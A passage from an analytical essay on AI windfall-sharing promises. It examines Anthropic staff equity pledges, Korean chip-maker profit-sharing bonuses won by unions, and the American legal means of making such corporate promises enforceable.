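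Shares also discourage people from resigning, because employees who leave usually lose any shares they haven't yet earned. Employees have less reason to stay once they can sell. An employee who has turned $10 million of stock into cash no longer needs the salary, and loses nothing if a later promise lowers the share price. Pollard reports that many Anthropic employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until the spring of 2027. After that, those who still want to oppose management will find it easier.

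The prospect of great wealth may also change who applies. Fore (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* that Anthropic has begun asking candidates what they would do if its stock fell to zero. Amodei is reportedly worried that AI workers are putting money before mission. A single interview question probably won't keep out people who want the money, since they can guess the right answer.

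### How Anthropic's staff bind themselves

Anthropic encourages employees to pledge to give away some of their shares by adding shares of its own. About half of the staff take part, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026). The company adds three shares for each one pledged by longer-serving employees and one for each share pledged by newer employees. Staff who joined before 2025 could reportedly pledge up to half of their equity, while those who joined later can pledge up to a quarter.

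If an early employee with $10 million of stock pledges half, Anthropic adds $15 million to the employee's $5 million, so charities receive $20 million. A newer employee with the same amount of stock can pledge $2.5 million, which Anthropic doubles to $5 million.

Employees have pledged about $23 billion in shares, according to a TechCrunch estimate that Canelakes cites, and Anthropic would add about $53 billion at a share price of $95. On those figures, about two-thirds of the pledged value qualifies for the more generous match.

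The matching scheme lets employees commit before they are rich. Someone who pledges half of a $200,000 stake gives up $100,000, and if the shares rise a hundredfold, the pledge is worth $10 million. That promise would be much harder to make after the shares had risen. The match also gives people a reason to keep their pledges, since an early employee who backed out would keep $10 million but cost charities $40 million. The founders have separately pledged 80% of their equity, but can revoke those pledges.

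The firmest step an employee can take is to transfer the shares. Many employees use donor-advised funds, accounts that hold donations until the donor recommends where to send them. Once the shares are in such a fund, the employee can't take them back. But the law doesn't require these funds to pay out anything in a given year, so a charity may wait a long time for the money.

The company's half of the bargain resembles a windfall-sharing commitment because Anthropic agreed to the match while it was still small, and the cost has grown with its share price. All its shareholders pay for the match, including outside investors. At $95 a share, the $53 billion match is about 3% of the company, so an employee with $10 million of stock who has pledged nothing contributes roughly $300,000 to causes that other people chose. Weinberg reports in *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* that the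 figures Anthropic gave outside investors before the share sale showed a non-cash expense for its giving.

Matching may even make staff less willing to support a gift by the whole company. If Anthropic gave away 5% of itself, the early employee in the example would lose $250,000 of the $5 million they had kept, and their chosen charities would lose $1 million. An employee who trusted those charities more than the company's choices would see this as a loss of $1.25 million, compared with $500,000 if they had never pledged. Unlike the promises in the race models, the match also doesn't reduce the desire to beat rivals, because employees and their chosen charities both receive more if the company wins.

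### If AI takes over the research

Employees have this power only while the company needs them. Mowshowitz says that Anthropic's core business plan is "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if this fails. A company that succeeds may no longer need most of the employees it now fears losing.

Suppose a fifth of a company's researchers threaten to walk out. If people do all the research, the walkout might slow progress by 20%. If AI does 90% of it without their help, the walkout would slow progress by only 2%. If preventing the walkout was worth $5 billion to the company in the first case, it would be worth $500 million in the second.

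However, the remaining researchers could gain power for a while. If each directs a large team of AI agents that nobody else knows how to manage, losing a fifth of the researchers would still remove a fifth of the company's output, and each departure would remove more output than before because each researcher produces more. How long this lasts depends on how easily the company can hand a departing researcher's agents to a colleague or another AI system.

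Automation would also reduce the number of insiders who could warn the public. If only 20 people understand how a company makes its money, instead of 2,000, executives can more easily choose them for their loyalty, and journalists or regulators will find fewer witnesses. Former staff would be credible at first, but their knowledge would soon be out of date.

This is a particular problem for a windfall promise, because a company is most likely to owe the money once AI can do most paid work, including the company's own research. Employees could therefore lose their leverage just as payment falls due. They are in a much better position to demand a contract now, while the company still needs them and the expected cost of signing is low, than to threaten a walkout later if it refuses to pay.

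## Unions that bargain for a share of AI profits

Researchers who want their company to sign a promise to share AI profits have to find colleagues willing to risk their jobs for it. A union already speaks for its members, and in most democracies the law protects its right to bargain and, within limits, to strike. If bargaining succeeds, the union gets a collective agreement, a contract it can enforce against the employer.

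A union that bargains for a share of profits needs a formula for calculating it. General Motors' agreement with the United Auto Workers pays about $1,000 per worker for each $1 billion of North American profit, so workers received up to $14,500 each for 2024, when that profit was about $14.5 billion. The agreement sets how long the formula lasts, so the company can't drop it after one expensive year. The union can check the profit figure against published accounts, and an American employer that says it can't afford a demand may have to show the union its books. Under most American agreements, an arbitrator settles disputes about what the company owes. The threat of a strike matters mainly before signing and at renewal, because many agreements forbid strikes in between.

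### SK hynix gives up its bonus cap

The best test of this model so far comes from South Korea. AI data centres need huge amounts of fast memory, and the two Korean companies that make much of it, SK hynix and Samsung Electronics, have earned exceptional profits.

SK hynix had put 10% of its operating profit (profit before interest and tax) into a bonus pool since 2021, but it capped each employee's bonus at 1,000% of monthly base salary, or half a year's pay. During the 2025 talks, the company offered to raise this cap to 1,700%, Asia Business Daily reported. On 1 September, it agreed to remove the cap and keep the 10% formula for ten years. It would pay 80% of each bonus at once and the rest over the next two years, according to Asia Business Daily's *SK Hynix Labor and Management Reach Tentative Agreement on 6% Wage Increase*.

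The company's operating profit for 2025 was 47.2 trillion won, about $32 billion, so the formula gives a pool of about 4.7 trillion won. The Investor reports that each employee received 2,964% of monthly base salary. For someone earning 100 million won a year, that was 148.2 million won. The old cap would have limited the bonus to 50 million won.

Then profits rose about fivefold. In August 2026, SK hynix expected to make 250 trillion won that year (Nam, 2026, *SK hynix labor, management reach tentative agreement for 2026 wages*). Ten per cent of that is 25 trillion won, an average of roughly 700 million won, or more than $500,000, for each of about 35,000 employees.

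### Samsung settles on the eve of a strike

Samsung's staff had a similar bonus, capped at half a year's salary, and SK hynix's deal made them want a better one. Membership of Samsung's largest union rose from about 6,300 in September 2025 to more than 76,000 the following April, according to JURIST's *Samsung Electronics reaches last-minute wage deal with labor union* (2026). The union demanded 15% of the chip division's operating profit, with no cap (SamMobile, 2026). When mediation failed, it called an 18-day strike starting on 21 May.

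The strike never began. The labour minister, Kim Young-hoon, joined the talks in person, and the two sides signed a deal on 20 May. Samsung kept the old capped bonus and added an uncapped pool of 10.5% of the chip division's profit, payable in shares. Quartz (2026) reports that 73.7% of voting members approved it. The deal covers about 78,000 employees, who could receive about $370,000 each on average for 2026 (Sobhan, 2026, *Samsung avoids strike as workers approve massive bonus deal*).

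The table compares the two formulas, including the changes that SK hynix's unions accepted in September 2026.

| | SK hynix | Samsung's chip division |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus pool | 10% of operating profit | 10.5% of the division's operating profit, on top of the old bonus |
| Annual profit needed | Any profit | 200 trillion won until 2028, then 100 trillion |
| Form of payment | Half cash, half shares | Shares, a third of which staff can sell at once |
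| Runs until | 2034 | 2035 |
| Estimated bonus for 2026 | About 700 million won each | About 626 million won for a memory worker with a base salary of 80 million, including the old bonus |

Samsung's version is closer to a windfall-sharing commitment, because an ordinary year's profit triggers nothing. But Samsung signed it late, with the boom well under way. The amount owed also jumps at the threshold. At a profit of 199 trillion won the company owes nothing from the new pool, and at 200 trillion it owes 21 trillion. The brackets in the Windfall Clause avoid such a jump. It hardly matters in 2026, since the division had already made more than 249 trillion won by the end of September, according to 凤凰网's *SK海力士单季人均2.3亿韩元！存储双雄奖金发疯了* (2026). That is enough for a pool of at least 26 trillion won.

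### What happened when the money came due

SK hynix had promised to pay the bonus in cash, but a year into the contract, management asked to pay 60% of it in company shares. Production workers rejected this in August by 25 votes out of about 15,000. Three weeks later, 57% of them accepted an even split between cash and shares.

In return, the company agreed to make up the difference in cash if employees' shares had lost value by the close of the first day they could sell them, according to *SK하이닉스 임단협 3주 만에 가결…PS 세금 보전·이연금 일시지급* (권, 2026). It also released the deferred part of the previous year's bonus early, with interest of 4.5% a year. The unions agreed to let the company defer up to 3% of wages when it makes a loss. Many employees still felt cheated, and some formed a new union in protest, according to *SK hynix unions agree to receive half of bonuses in cash* (Nam, 2026).

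Even so, the 10% survived the rise in profits. SK hynix needed consent even to change just the form of payment, and it barely got it. A company that has made a promise to the general public doesn't need anyone's consent to change it.

Samsung has not yet paid its first bonus under the new formula, and it needs shareholders to approve the payment in shares at their March 2027 meeting. 박 (2026), in *삼성전자 전삼노 "성과급 추인 거절"…초기업 "합의 유효*, reports that one of Samsung's unions voted in early December 2026 to reject the chip bonus and prepare a legal challenge. The union that led the negotiations says the agreement remains valid, and a court has already dismissed another union's attempt to suspend it.

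### Shareholders and the government object

In July, a group of small shareholders filed criminal complaints against the chief executives of Samsung and SK hynix (Lee, 2026, *Shareholder group files criminal complaints over Samsung, SK hynix bonus deals*). The industry minister, Kim Jung-kwan, took up their argument that investors bear the risk but have no say in the bonuses. He said the government was considering a law to require shareholder approval (Nam, 2026, *Profit-linked bonuses at Samsung, SK unlikely to spread across Korean biz*). The Korean Confederation of Trade Unions replied that negotiating how to share the fruits of labour is one of a union's most basic jobs.

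SK hynix plans to return about 100 trillion won to its shareholders for 2026, according to *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil* (Nam, 2026). That is about four times the expected bonus pool.

On 3 September, the labour ministry issued guidelines under which companies need not bargain over bonuses linked to profits and unions may not strike for them. Existing agreements stay valid, and companies can still agree to new ones (Money Today, *Government*, 2026). Kim Young-hoon, who had helped to settle the dispute at Samsung, said that a strike like the one planned there would now be illegal (Money Today, 2026). According to The Korea Herald, courts don't have to follow the guidelines, so a union might still win a case.

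Unions may still strike for a fixed sum or a percentage of salary. The Federation of Korean Trade Unions complained that unions would have to demand a new amount every year, Financial News (2026) reports. This is a serious loss for windfall sharing, because a union that asks for a fixed sum each year has to bargain after the windfall has arrived, when the company knows exactly what sharing it would cost. The SK hynix formula, by contrast, settled the workers' share before anyone knew that profits would reach 250 trillion won.

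### What workers get without a formula

Companies share some unexpected gains even when no contract obliges them to. In *Who Profits from Patents?* (2019), Kline, Petkova, Williams and Zidar compared American companies whose patent applications passed their first review with similar companies whose applications did not. A valuable patent raised the company's productivity and its workers' pay. On average, workers received about 30 cents of every extra dollar the patent generated.

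Workers who had been at the company since the year of the application received about twice the average share of the money, while starting pay for new recruits didn't change. Men and people in the better-paid half of the workforce gained most. Kline and colleagues concluded that the companies were sharing with the people who would be most expensive to replace.

The Korean formulas look modest next to the patent study's 30 cents in the dollar, but the comparison is rough. The patent study counted all pay and covered much smaller companies, while the Korean bonuses come on top of ordinary wage rises. *Firms and Labor Market Inequality* (Card, Cardoso, Heining and Kline, 2018), a review of studies of many countries, found much weaker sharing, with wages typically rising by 0.5% to 1.5% when a company's productivity rises by 10%. Neither study suggests that SK hynix would have paid bonuses worth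 several years' salary without a contract.

### Other bargains over automation

Unions elsewhere have mostly used their power to protect jobs and control how employers use the technology. Dockworkers on the American east and Gulf coasts ratified a six-year contract in February 2025 that raised wages by about 62% and kept limits on automated equipment. They also receive "container royalties", funded by a charge on containerised cargo that employers began paying in 1960 to compensate dockworkers for the work that containers would eliminate. The charge has existed for more than 60 years, so a levy on a labour-saving technology can last. But the yearly payments go only to dockworkers who have worked enough hours, so they don't compensate people whose jobs disappeared.

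Video-game performers won a different kind of protection in July 2025, after a strike of almost 11 months. Companies must get their consent before using AI to copy their voice or movements, and must pay them for the copy. In Australia, the Commonwealth Bank cut 45 jobs, claiming that an AI phone system had made the staff unnecessary. It reversed the cuts in August 2025 after the finance workers' union challenged that claim, but the workers got no share of what the system earned.

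### Who is left out

The settlement divided even Samsung's own staff. Employees in the divisions that make phones and televisions were to receive shares worth 6 million won (Financial News, *Samsung Electronics to Pay Semiconductor Special Bonuses for 10 Years*, 2026), about a hundredth of a memory worker's estimated bonus. In a smaller union made up largely of people outside the chip business, only 21.1% voted for the deal. By 4 June, the main union had 58,270 members and no longer represented half of the workforce (김, *삼성전자 초기업노조 결국 '과반' 지위 잃어…2·3 노조는 세불리기*, 2026).

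Workers at suppliers may do worse still. Asia Business Daily warns that large companies could recover the cost of bonuses by squeezing their subcontractors. It also reports that at HD Hyundai Heavy Industries, a shipbuilder whose own union wants 30% of operating profit, subcontractors' unions are demanding the same bonuses as the company's direct employees. A Korean law in force since March 2026 helps them somewhat by requiring certain companies to bargain with their contractors' workers.

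Alongside the settlement, Samsung announced a plan to raise 5 trillion won over five years for suppliers, education and people in need. That is 1 trillion won a year, less than 4% of the bonus pool that the chip division's profits had generated by September.

If SK hynix split its expected 25 trillion won among South Korea's roughly 52 million people, each would get about 480,000 won, or roughly $350. The public recovers part of the bonuses through income tax, but that money goes to the Korean state, and people in poorer countries get nothing.

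It is also unclear why 35,000 employees have a better claim to this windfall than everyone else. South Korea's Supreme Court has ruled that one of Samsung's profit-linked bonuses doesn't count as wages, partly because it depends more on market conditions than on employees' work, according to Asia Business Daily's *How Far Is the Samsung Electronics Performance Bonus Strike Legal?*. The workers can answer that shareholders didn't create the AI boom either, but both arguments leave room for the public to claim a share.

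A fixed pool can give union members a reason to welcome job losses. If SK hynix replaced half its staff with machines and still made 250 trillion won, the remaining 17,500 employees would get about 1.4 billion won each instead of 700 million. Workers' total share of profits would stay the same, but those who had lost their jobs would get none of it.

Automation would also weaken the next strike, as it would a walkout by AI researchers. If an 18-day strike had stopped all production at Samsung's chip division, and the company could not make up the sales later, the division would have lost about 21 trillion won at its rate of profit in the third quarter of 2026. It would have lost far less if machines had kept most of the production going. The video-game performers have a partial defence, because they can suspend their consent to new AI-generated material during a strike. Chip workers have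 no equivalent right, and under the Korean guidelines employers do not have to bargain over whether to introduce AI. But chip workers do have contracts that last until 2034 and 2035, which may still be in force after the workers have lost much of their power to strike.

### Whether wider schemes could copy the formula

Defenders of these deals can reply that the first agreement makes the next one easier. Samsung's workers won their formula less than nine months after SK hynix's, and unions in the car industry and heavy industry soon made similar demands, often along with demands for protection against AI, according to The Straits Times' *Samsung’s $516,400 bonus fuels labour disputes across South Korea* (2026). A public scheme could copy the deals' percentage of published profit, ten-year term, and mix of cash and shares. Executives would find it harder to call such a contract unworkable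 if they already paid their own staff under one.

Unions have occasionally tried to secure a share of profits for people outside the company. In 1958, the United Auto Workers proposed that car companies keep half of any profits above 10% of their capital, and give a quarter to workers and a quarter to customers as rebates. The companies refused. In 1976, Sweden's main trade union confederation adopted a plan under which larger companies would issue new shares each year, worth 20% of their profits, to funds that employees' representatives would control. The shares would belong to workers collectively, including those at less profitable companies. Parliament passed a much weaker version in 1983, and a new government abolished the funds after the 1991 election.

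The Korean deals may have set a precedent for opponents as well, since the government moved to restrict such demands within four months of Samsung's settlement. A public scheme would need someone to check the accounts, refuse unfavourable changes and sue if the company didn't pay, as the union does. The distributor in the Windfall Clause could do all of that, but it couldn't call a strike to get the contract signed. It would depend on employees, a government or the company's own interest in signing.

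## What makes the promise legally binding

Samsung's chip workers can sue over an unpaid bonus because their union signed a contract. But if a company promises in a press release to share its windfall with the public, usually nobody can sue if it later keeps the money.

A company that announces it will share AI profits asks for nothing in return, and it rarely fixes an amount, a date and a recipient, so a judge would have little to enforce. American courts are slow to treat companies' optimistic statements as promises. In the 1980s, General Motors obtained tax reductions from Ypsilanti Township in Michigan after telling officials that its investment would keep people employed at the Willow Run car plant. It later decided to move the work to Texas. In February 1993 a local judge ordered it to stay, but a state appeals court overturned the order six months later because it thought any company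 seeking a tax reduction would talk about jobs in this way. People who read a press release about AI profits would have a weaker case than the township, which had given up tax revenue, because they have usually given up nothing.

A regulator might act if the company used the promise to sell its products. But the regulator would have to show that the company deceived its customers, and a company that meant what it said and later changed its mind may not have deceived anyone.

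### Five ways to make it enforceable

Under American law, a company can make the promise more binding in several ways. They differ most in who has standing (the legal right to bring a claim to court) and who can change the terms.

| Form | Who can usually sue | What they must prove | Who can change the terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | The other party, such as the distributor | A bargain, and a payment that fell due | The two parties together |
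| Charitable pledge | The charity | A definite promise and, in some states, that the charity acted on it | The company and the charity together |
| Promise to named third parties | The people named | That the contract was meant to give them a right | The original parties, until the people named accept the promise, rely on it or sue |
| Charter provision | Shareholders | That the company is breaking its own charter | The board and a majority of the votes |
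| Charitable trust | The trustee, or a state attorney general if the trustee misbehaves | That the property belongs to the trust | Usually only a court |

A contract requires each side to give something, which lawyers call consideration, but the two sides don't have to give equal amounts. *New Sequence—Towards a worldwide, watertight Windfall Clause*, a series John Bridge began as a law student, suggests that in the United States the distributor could pay $1 or agree to publicise the company's promise. Real work is safer than a token dollar because some judges disregard a payment that is plainly a pretence. O'Keefe and colleagues propose that the distributor publicise the company's giving and set up charitable programmes.

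A contract's weakness is that the two parties can rewrite it. If the company gained influence over the distributor's board, the distributor might accept $1 billion to settle a $100 billion debt. O'Keefe and colleagues borrow a safeguard from the legal scholar Geoffrey Manne, who proposed that charities appoint "contract plaintiffs". These are outsiders whom the charity's charter gives the right to monitor its managers and sue them if they neglect its purpose.

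### Pledges to a charity

A company might promise money to a charity and get nothing in return. Section 90 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, a summary of American contract law that judges often follow, covers such promises. Ordinarily, someone who gave nothing for a promise must show that they relied on it, that the promisor should have expected this, and that only enforcement would avoid an injustice. But under the section's second part, a charity doesn't have to show that it relied on the promise.

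In one of the Restatement's examples, a donor promises a university $100,000 in five instalments and dies after paying two. The donor's estate must pay the rest because the university has carried on with its fundraising campaign.

Not every state goes so far. O'Keefe and colleagues note that California and New York still require the charity, or someone else, to have acted because of the promise. New York's courts have interpreted this requirement loosely. In 1927, the state's highest court made a donor's estate pay the balance of a $5,000 pledge to Allegheny College, because the college had accepted the first $1,000 and so had implicitly agreed to name a fund after her. Massachusetts was stricter in 1989, when its highest court refused to enforce a dying man's spoken promise of $25,000 to his synagogue, which had done no more than put the money in its budget.

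O'Keefe and colleagues conclude that a windfall promise would bind the company even if it were purely a gift, since setting up a distributor would meet the stricter states' requirements. But section 90 allows a judge to limit the remedy "as justice requires". If a charity had spent $10 million preparing to distribute $100 billion, a cautious judge could award it only the $10 million. A contract with real duties on both sides avoids that risk.

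### Promises to people who didn't sign

A contract between a company and a distributor can also give other people the right to sue, but only if the two parties intend that, and not merely because those people would benefit. California's Supreme Court applied this rule in Martinez v. Socoma Companies (1974). Several companies had taken federal money to train and employ disadvantaged residents of East Los Angeles, and had largely failed to do so. The residents sued, but the court held that the government had signed the contracts to help the neighbourhood as a whole and had not meant to let each resident claim damages.

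A windfall contract "for the benefit of humanity" would probably not give members of the public the right to sue if the company broke it. The company and the distributor could give people that right by naming a group, such as every adult resident of a town, and stating that each member may sue. Few companies would agree to that for a large group, since it would expose them to thousands of lawsuits over one payment.

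### Charters and trusts

A company can write the promise into its charter, the founding document it files with the state. Directors must obey the charter, and shareholders can sue them if they don't. But shareholders would have little reason to sue to make their own company give money away, and a charity that owns no shares could not sue at all. In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, the board and a majority of the voting shares can normally amend the charter. A founder with 50.1% of the votes and a friendly board could therefore delete the promise shortly before the company had to pay.

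Two changes would make deletion harder. The charter could require the distributor's consent, for example by giving the distributor a special class of share with a veto. Or the distributor could buy an ordinary share and sign a contract as a shareholder. Under the Delaware Code's *Powers* subchapter, a company can promise a shareholder to take certain actions, or not to take them without someone's approval. Such a contract can't override the charter, so the company would have to make sure the two agree.

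A trust is firmer than a contract because the company no longer owns the property. If a company puts $50 billion of shares into an irrevocable charitable trust, the trustee owns them and must use them for the stated purpose. The directors can't vote to take them back, and a court will normally alter the purpose only if it has become impossible, unlawful or impractical. But a trust has to hold something that already exists, so it can't hold profits that a company might earn in 2040. The trustee could instead hold the company's signed contract to share those profits, with the right to sue on it, but the trust would then be only as strong as the contract.

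Trusts are also hard to enforce. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that usually only a state attorney general has standing to sue the managers of a charity for misusing its money, and attorneys general have little incentive to do so. Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI could have clarified whether donors can sue too. According to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), Musk gave $38 million in OpenAI's early years and argued that its leaders then secretly turned to making money. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that he wanted $150 billion in damages to go to a charitable trust and asked the court to undo OpenAI's for-profit structure.

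In May 2026, after a three-week trial, an advisory jury took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, and the judge adopted the verdict and dismissed his claims against OpenAI. The court therefore never decided whether donors to a nonprofit AI laboratory can challenge its conversion into a business. The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit* reports that California's attorney general had declined to join the suit, and that the conventional view leaves enforcement to the states. Musk, one of the world's richest people, failed to get an answer, so a member of the public who hasn't donated has even less reason for confidence. The attorneys general's agreements with OpenAI suggest that states can be effective when they do act.

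### Whether directors may give the money away

All of these forms work only if the directors had the right to sign. Early American courts thought that giving to charity was beyond a board's powers, as Open Casebook's *DGCL Sec. 122* explains. Legislatures and judges gradually abandoned that view. In A.P. Smith v. Barlow (1953), shareholders of a New Jersey manufacturer objected to its gift of $1,500 to Princeton University. The state's Supreme Court upheld the gift, partly because it thought private companies depend on a society with healthy universities. The Delaware Code now lets every corporation donate "for the public welfare or for charitable, scientific or educational purposes".

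Directors must still use this power for the good of the company. Under the business judgement rule, a Delaware court will not normally overturn a decision if the directors informed themselves, had no personal interest in it and honestly believed it would help the company, even if the expected benefit was as vague as goodwill.

For gifts, Delaware judges also ask whether the amount is reasonable. In Theodora v. Henderson (1969), a shareholder challenged a company's gift of $528,000 in shares to a foundation that planned a camp for underprivileged boys. The gift was less than 3% of the company's income that year, which was about $19 million. The judge compared this with the 5% of income that companies could then deduct for charitable gifts, and approved it. O'Keefe and colleagues use a limit of 10%. They found only one Delaware case that tested it, a dispute over corporate money for a museum.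 One side valued the gift at 7% of the company's net income and the other at 15% to 17%. The court called the gift reasonable without deciding which valuation was right, but it was approving a settlement, so the case is weak support for a gift of 17%.

The directors' reasons for making the promise also matter. In eBay v. Newmark (2010), the two controlling shareholders of craigslist, the classified-advertising site, had adopted measures against eBay, which owned about 28% of the company. They wanted to preserve craigslist's culture of community service. The judge struck down the main measure, reasoning that directors of a for-profit company can't adopt a policy that openly aims not to maximise its value for shareholders. He was reviewing a takeover defence, which Delaware courts examine more strictly than a donation. Even so, a board that signs a windfall promise would be wise to record what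 it expects the company to gain in recruits, customers and political goodwill, and to avoid announcing that it is putting humanity ahead of its shareholders.

### A huge gift that was once improbable

O'Keefe and colleagues conclude that Delaware law allows directors to sign the Windfall Clause. They argue that a court should judge the promise by its expected cost on the day of signing, as it would judge a grant of stock options. In their 2060 example, the directors would have to justify about $650 million rather than $488 billion a year.

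Some payments would look reasonable even in hindsight. Under the paper's schedule, the payment is more than 10% of pre-tax profit only when profit exceeds about 1.9% of gross world product, or $2.4 trillion in 2026. A company that earned $5 trillion this year would owe about $759 billion, or 15% of its profit.

Bostrom's version, which takes everything above a ceiling, and a flat pledge of 20% of a windfall are harder cases. Suppose directors sign the flat pledge when there is a 2% chance of a $5 trillion windfall in 20 years. As calculated earlier, the promise costs about $3 billion at signing and brings in benefits worth about the same. Twenty years later the windfall arrives, the company owes $1 trillion, and a shareholder sues to stop the payment.

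The shareholder would face at least two obstacles. The business judgement rule protects a sensible decision that turns out to be expensive. Delaware courts also generally allow only three years to challenge a breach of directors' duties, and O'Keefe and colleagues found that later payments under a contract don't restart that period. In Kahn v. Seaboard, a company had chartered seven ships for ten years in 1986. A shareholder who sued in 1990 argued that the wrong was continuing, but the court held that any wrong had occurred when the company signed the contract.

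Third, courts are reluctant to take contractual rights away from an innocent party. When shareholders challenged the sale of the energy company El Paso, the judge thought they would probably win but refused an order that would have overridden the buyer's contract. A distributor that had bargained honestly could expect similar protection, but one run by the chief executive's friends could not count on it. Directors who worked for the distributor would probably lose the protection of the business judgement rule.

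The same pledge is much less safe from legal challenge if the directors sign when there is an even chance of a windfall in two years. It then costs about $413 billion on the day of signing, against benefits worth about $3.1 billion. If the windfall arrives in two years, shareholders still have a year left to sue. Earlier promises are therefore cheaper and harder to challenge. O'Keefe and colleagues add that courts sometimes depart from precedent, and are more likely to do so for a contract this unusual.

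### What public benefit corporation status adds

OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies with a stated public purpose. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires directors to balance that purpose against shareholders' financial interests and the interests of everyone the company materially affects. This makes it safer for directors to sign a windfall promise, because they don't have to justify every gift by its eventual benefit to shareholders.

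The law does not require directors to give any particular sum. If a company whose stated purpose is to make AI benefit humanity made a profit of $2 trillion, its directors could give $100 billion to the poor, spend it on safety research or cut prices by that amount. They could also give $1 billion and reinvest the rest, reasoning that better AI will help people more than cash. Each option is a way of balancing the interests, and the law has no formula for choosing between them. A court will accept an informed decision by directors who have no conflict of interest unless "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve" it.

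The people whom the company is supposed to benefit can't sue, because the directors owe them no duty. Only shareholders can enforce the balance, and those who sue must together own at least 2% of the company. If the company is listed on a national stock exchange, they need either 2% or $2 million of shares, whichever is less. For a company worth $1 trillion, going public reduces the stake needed from $20 billion to $2 million. A foundation or a group of employees could easily hold that much, though they would still have to persuade a judge that the directors' choice was absurd.

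Even if a suit succeeds, the directors might pay little. Unless the charter provides otherwise, a failure to balance the interests doesn't count as bad faith or disloyalty if the directors had no conflict of interest, so the charter can generally protect them from paying damages. The company must report to its shareholders on its public purpose at least every two years, but has to publish the report only if its charter or bylaws require it. Shareholders can also vote to give up the status. A company that wants to bind itself to sharing 20% of a windfall has to put that commitment in writing somewhere else.

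### What a share prospectus adds

A company that sells shares to the public must describe its business in a prospectus. If the prospectus contains a false statement that would matter to investors, buyers can sue under federal law, often without proving that the company meant to mislead them. Directors and banks can be liable too. A company therefore takes a serious legal risk if its prospectus describes a revocable plan as a binding obligation or leaves out the company's right to cancel.

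This makes the description more reliable than a press release, but it doesn't oblige the company to carry out its plan. If the prospectus said truthfully that the company intended to give away 5% of its profits, and the board changed its mind four years later, the statement would still have been true when investors bought their shares. Investors would also struggle to show a loss, which damages in these cases depend on, because cancelling a $1 trillion donation would probably raise the share price. The charity expecting the donation would have no claim because it bought no shares.

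A prospectus is more useful for protecting a promise that is already binding. Investors who buy shares after reading about the promise have little ground to complain later that the directors gave away their money, since the price they paid should have reflected it. The prospectus also gives the distributor's lawyers a public record of what the company thought it owed.

### Breaking the promise before the windfall

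A binding promise is worth only what a court will order the company to pay. In *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, Bridge (2022) argues that this amount could be far too small. He wrote about English law but thought other countries with similar legal systems might have the same problem.

The usual remedy for a broken contract is damages, which should put the injured party where it would have been if the other side had kept its word. When the loss depends on an uncertain future, an English judge estimates the chance, and ignores it if it amounts only to "remote speculation". As Bridge accepts, this causes no difficulty if a company refuses to pay after earning the windfall, but it matters if the company breaks the contract before then.

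Suppose the company in the previous example sees a 50% chance of a $5 trillion windfall in two years, so its 20% pledge has an expected cost of $500 billion. It sells the AI division to another company that has made no promise. The buyer pays in its own shares, which go straight to the seller's shareholders. The distributor sues, but the judge doubts that any single business will soon earn trillions, puts the chance at 1%, and awards $10 billion in damages. If the judge considers the windfall too speculative, the distributor gets no damages. Lawyers call this efficient breach, because breaking the contract and paying damages costs less than keeping it.

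O'Keefe and colleagues had considered such a sale and thought it unlikely. The price would count towards the company's profit, so shareholders would lose by selling the division for less than it was worth. That reasoning holds if everyone knows the division's value. In Bridge's version, which he adapted from a reader's comment, a large shareholder knows that the division is about to become enormously profitable, but the court does not.

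The distributor could ask the judge to order the company to keep its promise instead of paying damages. Bridge expects English courts to refuse in several likely cases. They don't make such orders for a promise that was purely a gift. They may consider damages adequate when the company promised only money. And they won't force a company to break a later contract with a buyer who acted in good faith, so selling the AI could rule out the order.

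Bridge suggests several remedies, though he thinks none is foolproof. The distributor should give something in return for the promise. The contract could let a panel of experts estimate the chance of a windfall, although the company would want sceptics on it. It could also state that both sides consider a windfall a realistic possibility, but a judge might strike out that clause as a penalty. Promising shares would help, since English courts are more willing to order a company to hand over something unique. He also suggests a trust over the AI, which might let the distributor follow the technology to its buyer.

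Lenders have a stronger solution to a similar problem. A bank that lends against a company's patents and software can register a claim over them, and in the United States that claim generally survives a sale, because buyers can check the register. A distributor could demand the same protection. The company would resist, since banks are less willing to lend against property that someone else already has a claim on. But a buyer who knew about the claim would pay less for the AI, which would remove much of the reason to sell.

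American law may also favour the distributor in one respect, because American contracts include an implied duty of good faith. Bridge was unsure that every other country would imply one. But American courts require proof of lost profits with reasonable certainty, so a sceptical judge could weaken the distributor's claim there too.

### A company too powerful to sue

Bridge's argument assumes that courts keep working normally. Bridge stated this assumption in a later note and pointed out that the British Parliament could declare the agreement unlawful. O'Keefe and colleagues had already raised the possibility that a company with a windfall might defeat every legal challenge, or bribe and threaten judges, witnesses and lawmakers.

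In a critique written in 2020 and made public as *Jan Leike on the Windfall Clause*, the safety researcher Jan Leike argued that a company that earned $11 trillion in a year could rationally spend up to $10 trillion on lawyers to escape the clause for that year alone. If drafting the clause had cost $10 million, the company could spend a million times as much to fight it. He doubted that any court case had ever been so unequal. In the "McLibel" case, McDonald's spent several million dollars against two campaigners who spent about £30,000 over ten years, a ratio of less than a thousand to one.

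The $10 trillion figure applies to a clause that takes everything above $1 trillion. Under O'Keefe and colleagues' schedule, a company with the same profit would owe about $2 trillion, so it would have much less reason to fight. A commenter on Leike's critique also replied that legal spending has diminishing returns, because once a company has hired the best lawyers and examined all the evidence, the result depends mainly on the facts and the judge. The distributor needs enough money to reach that point, and O'Keefe and colleagues suggest making the company pay the distributor's legal fees and giving the distributor access to any AI that might help the company in court.

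Handing over assets in advance protects the promise better. If the distributor already holds $50 billion in assets such as shares or warrants, the company has to sue to get them back, and any delay favours the distributor. But the company gives up something valuable on the day it signs, whereas a conditional promise costs it very little. An early transfer also secures only the assets handed over, so if the company later owes $1 trillion, the distributor still has to collect the other $950 billion.

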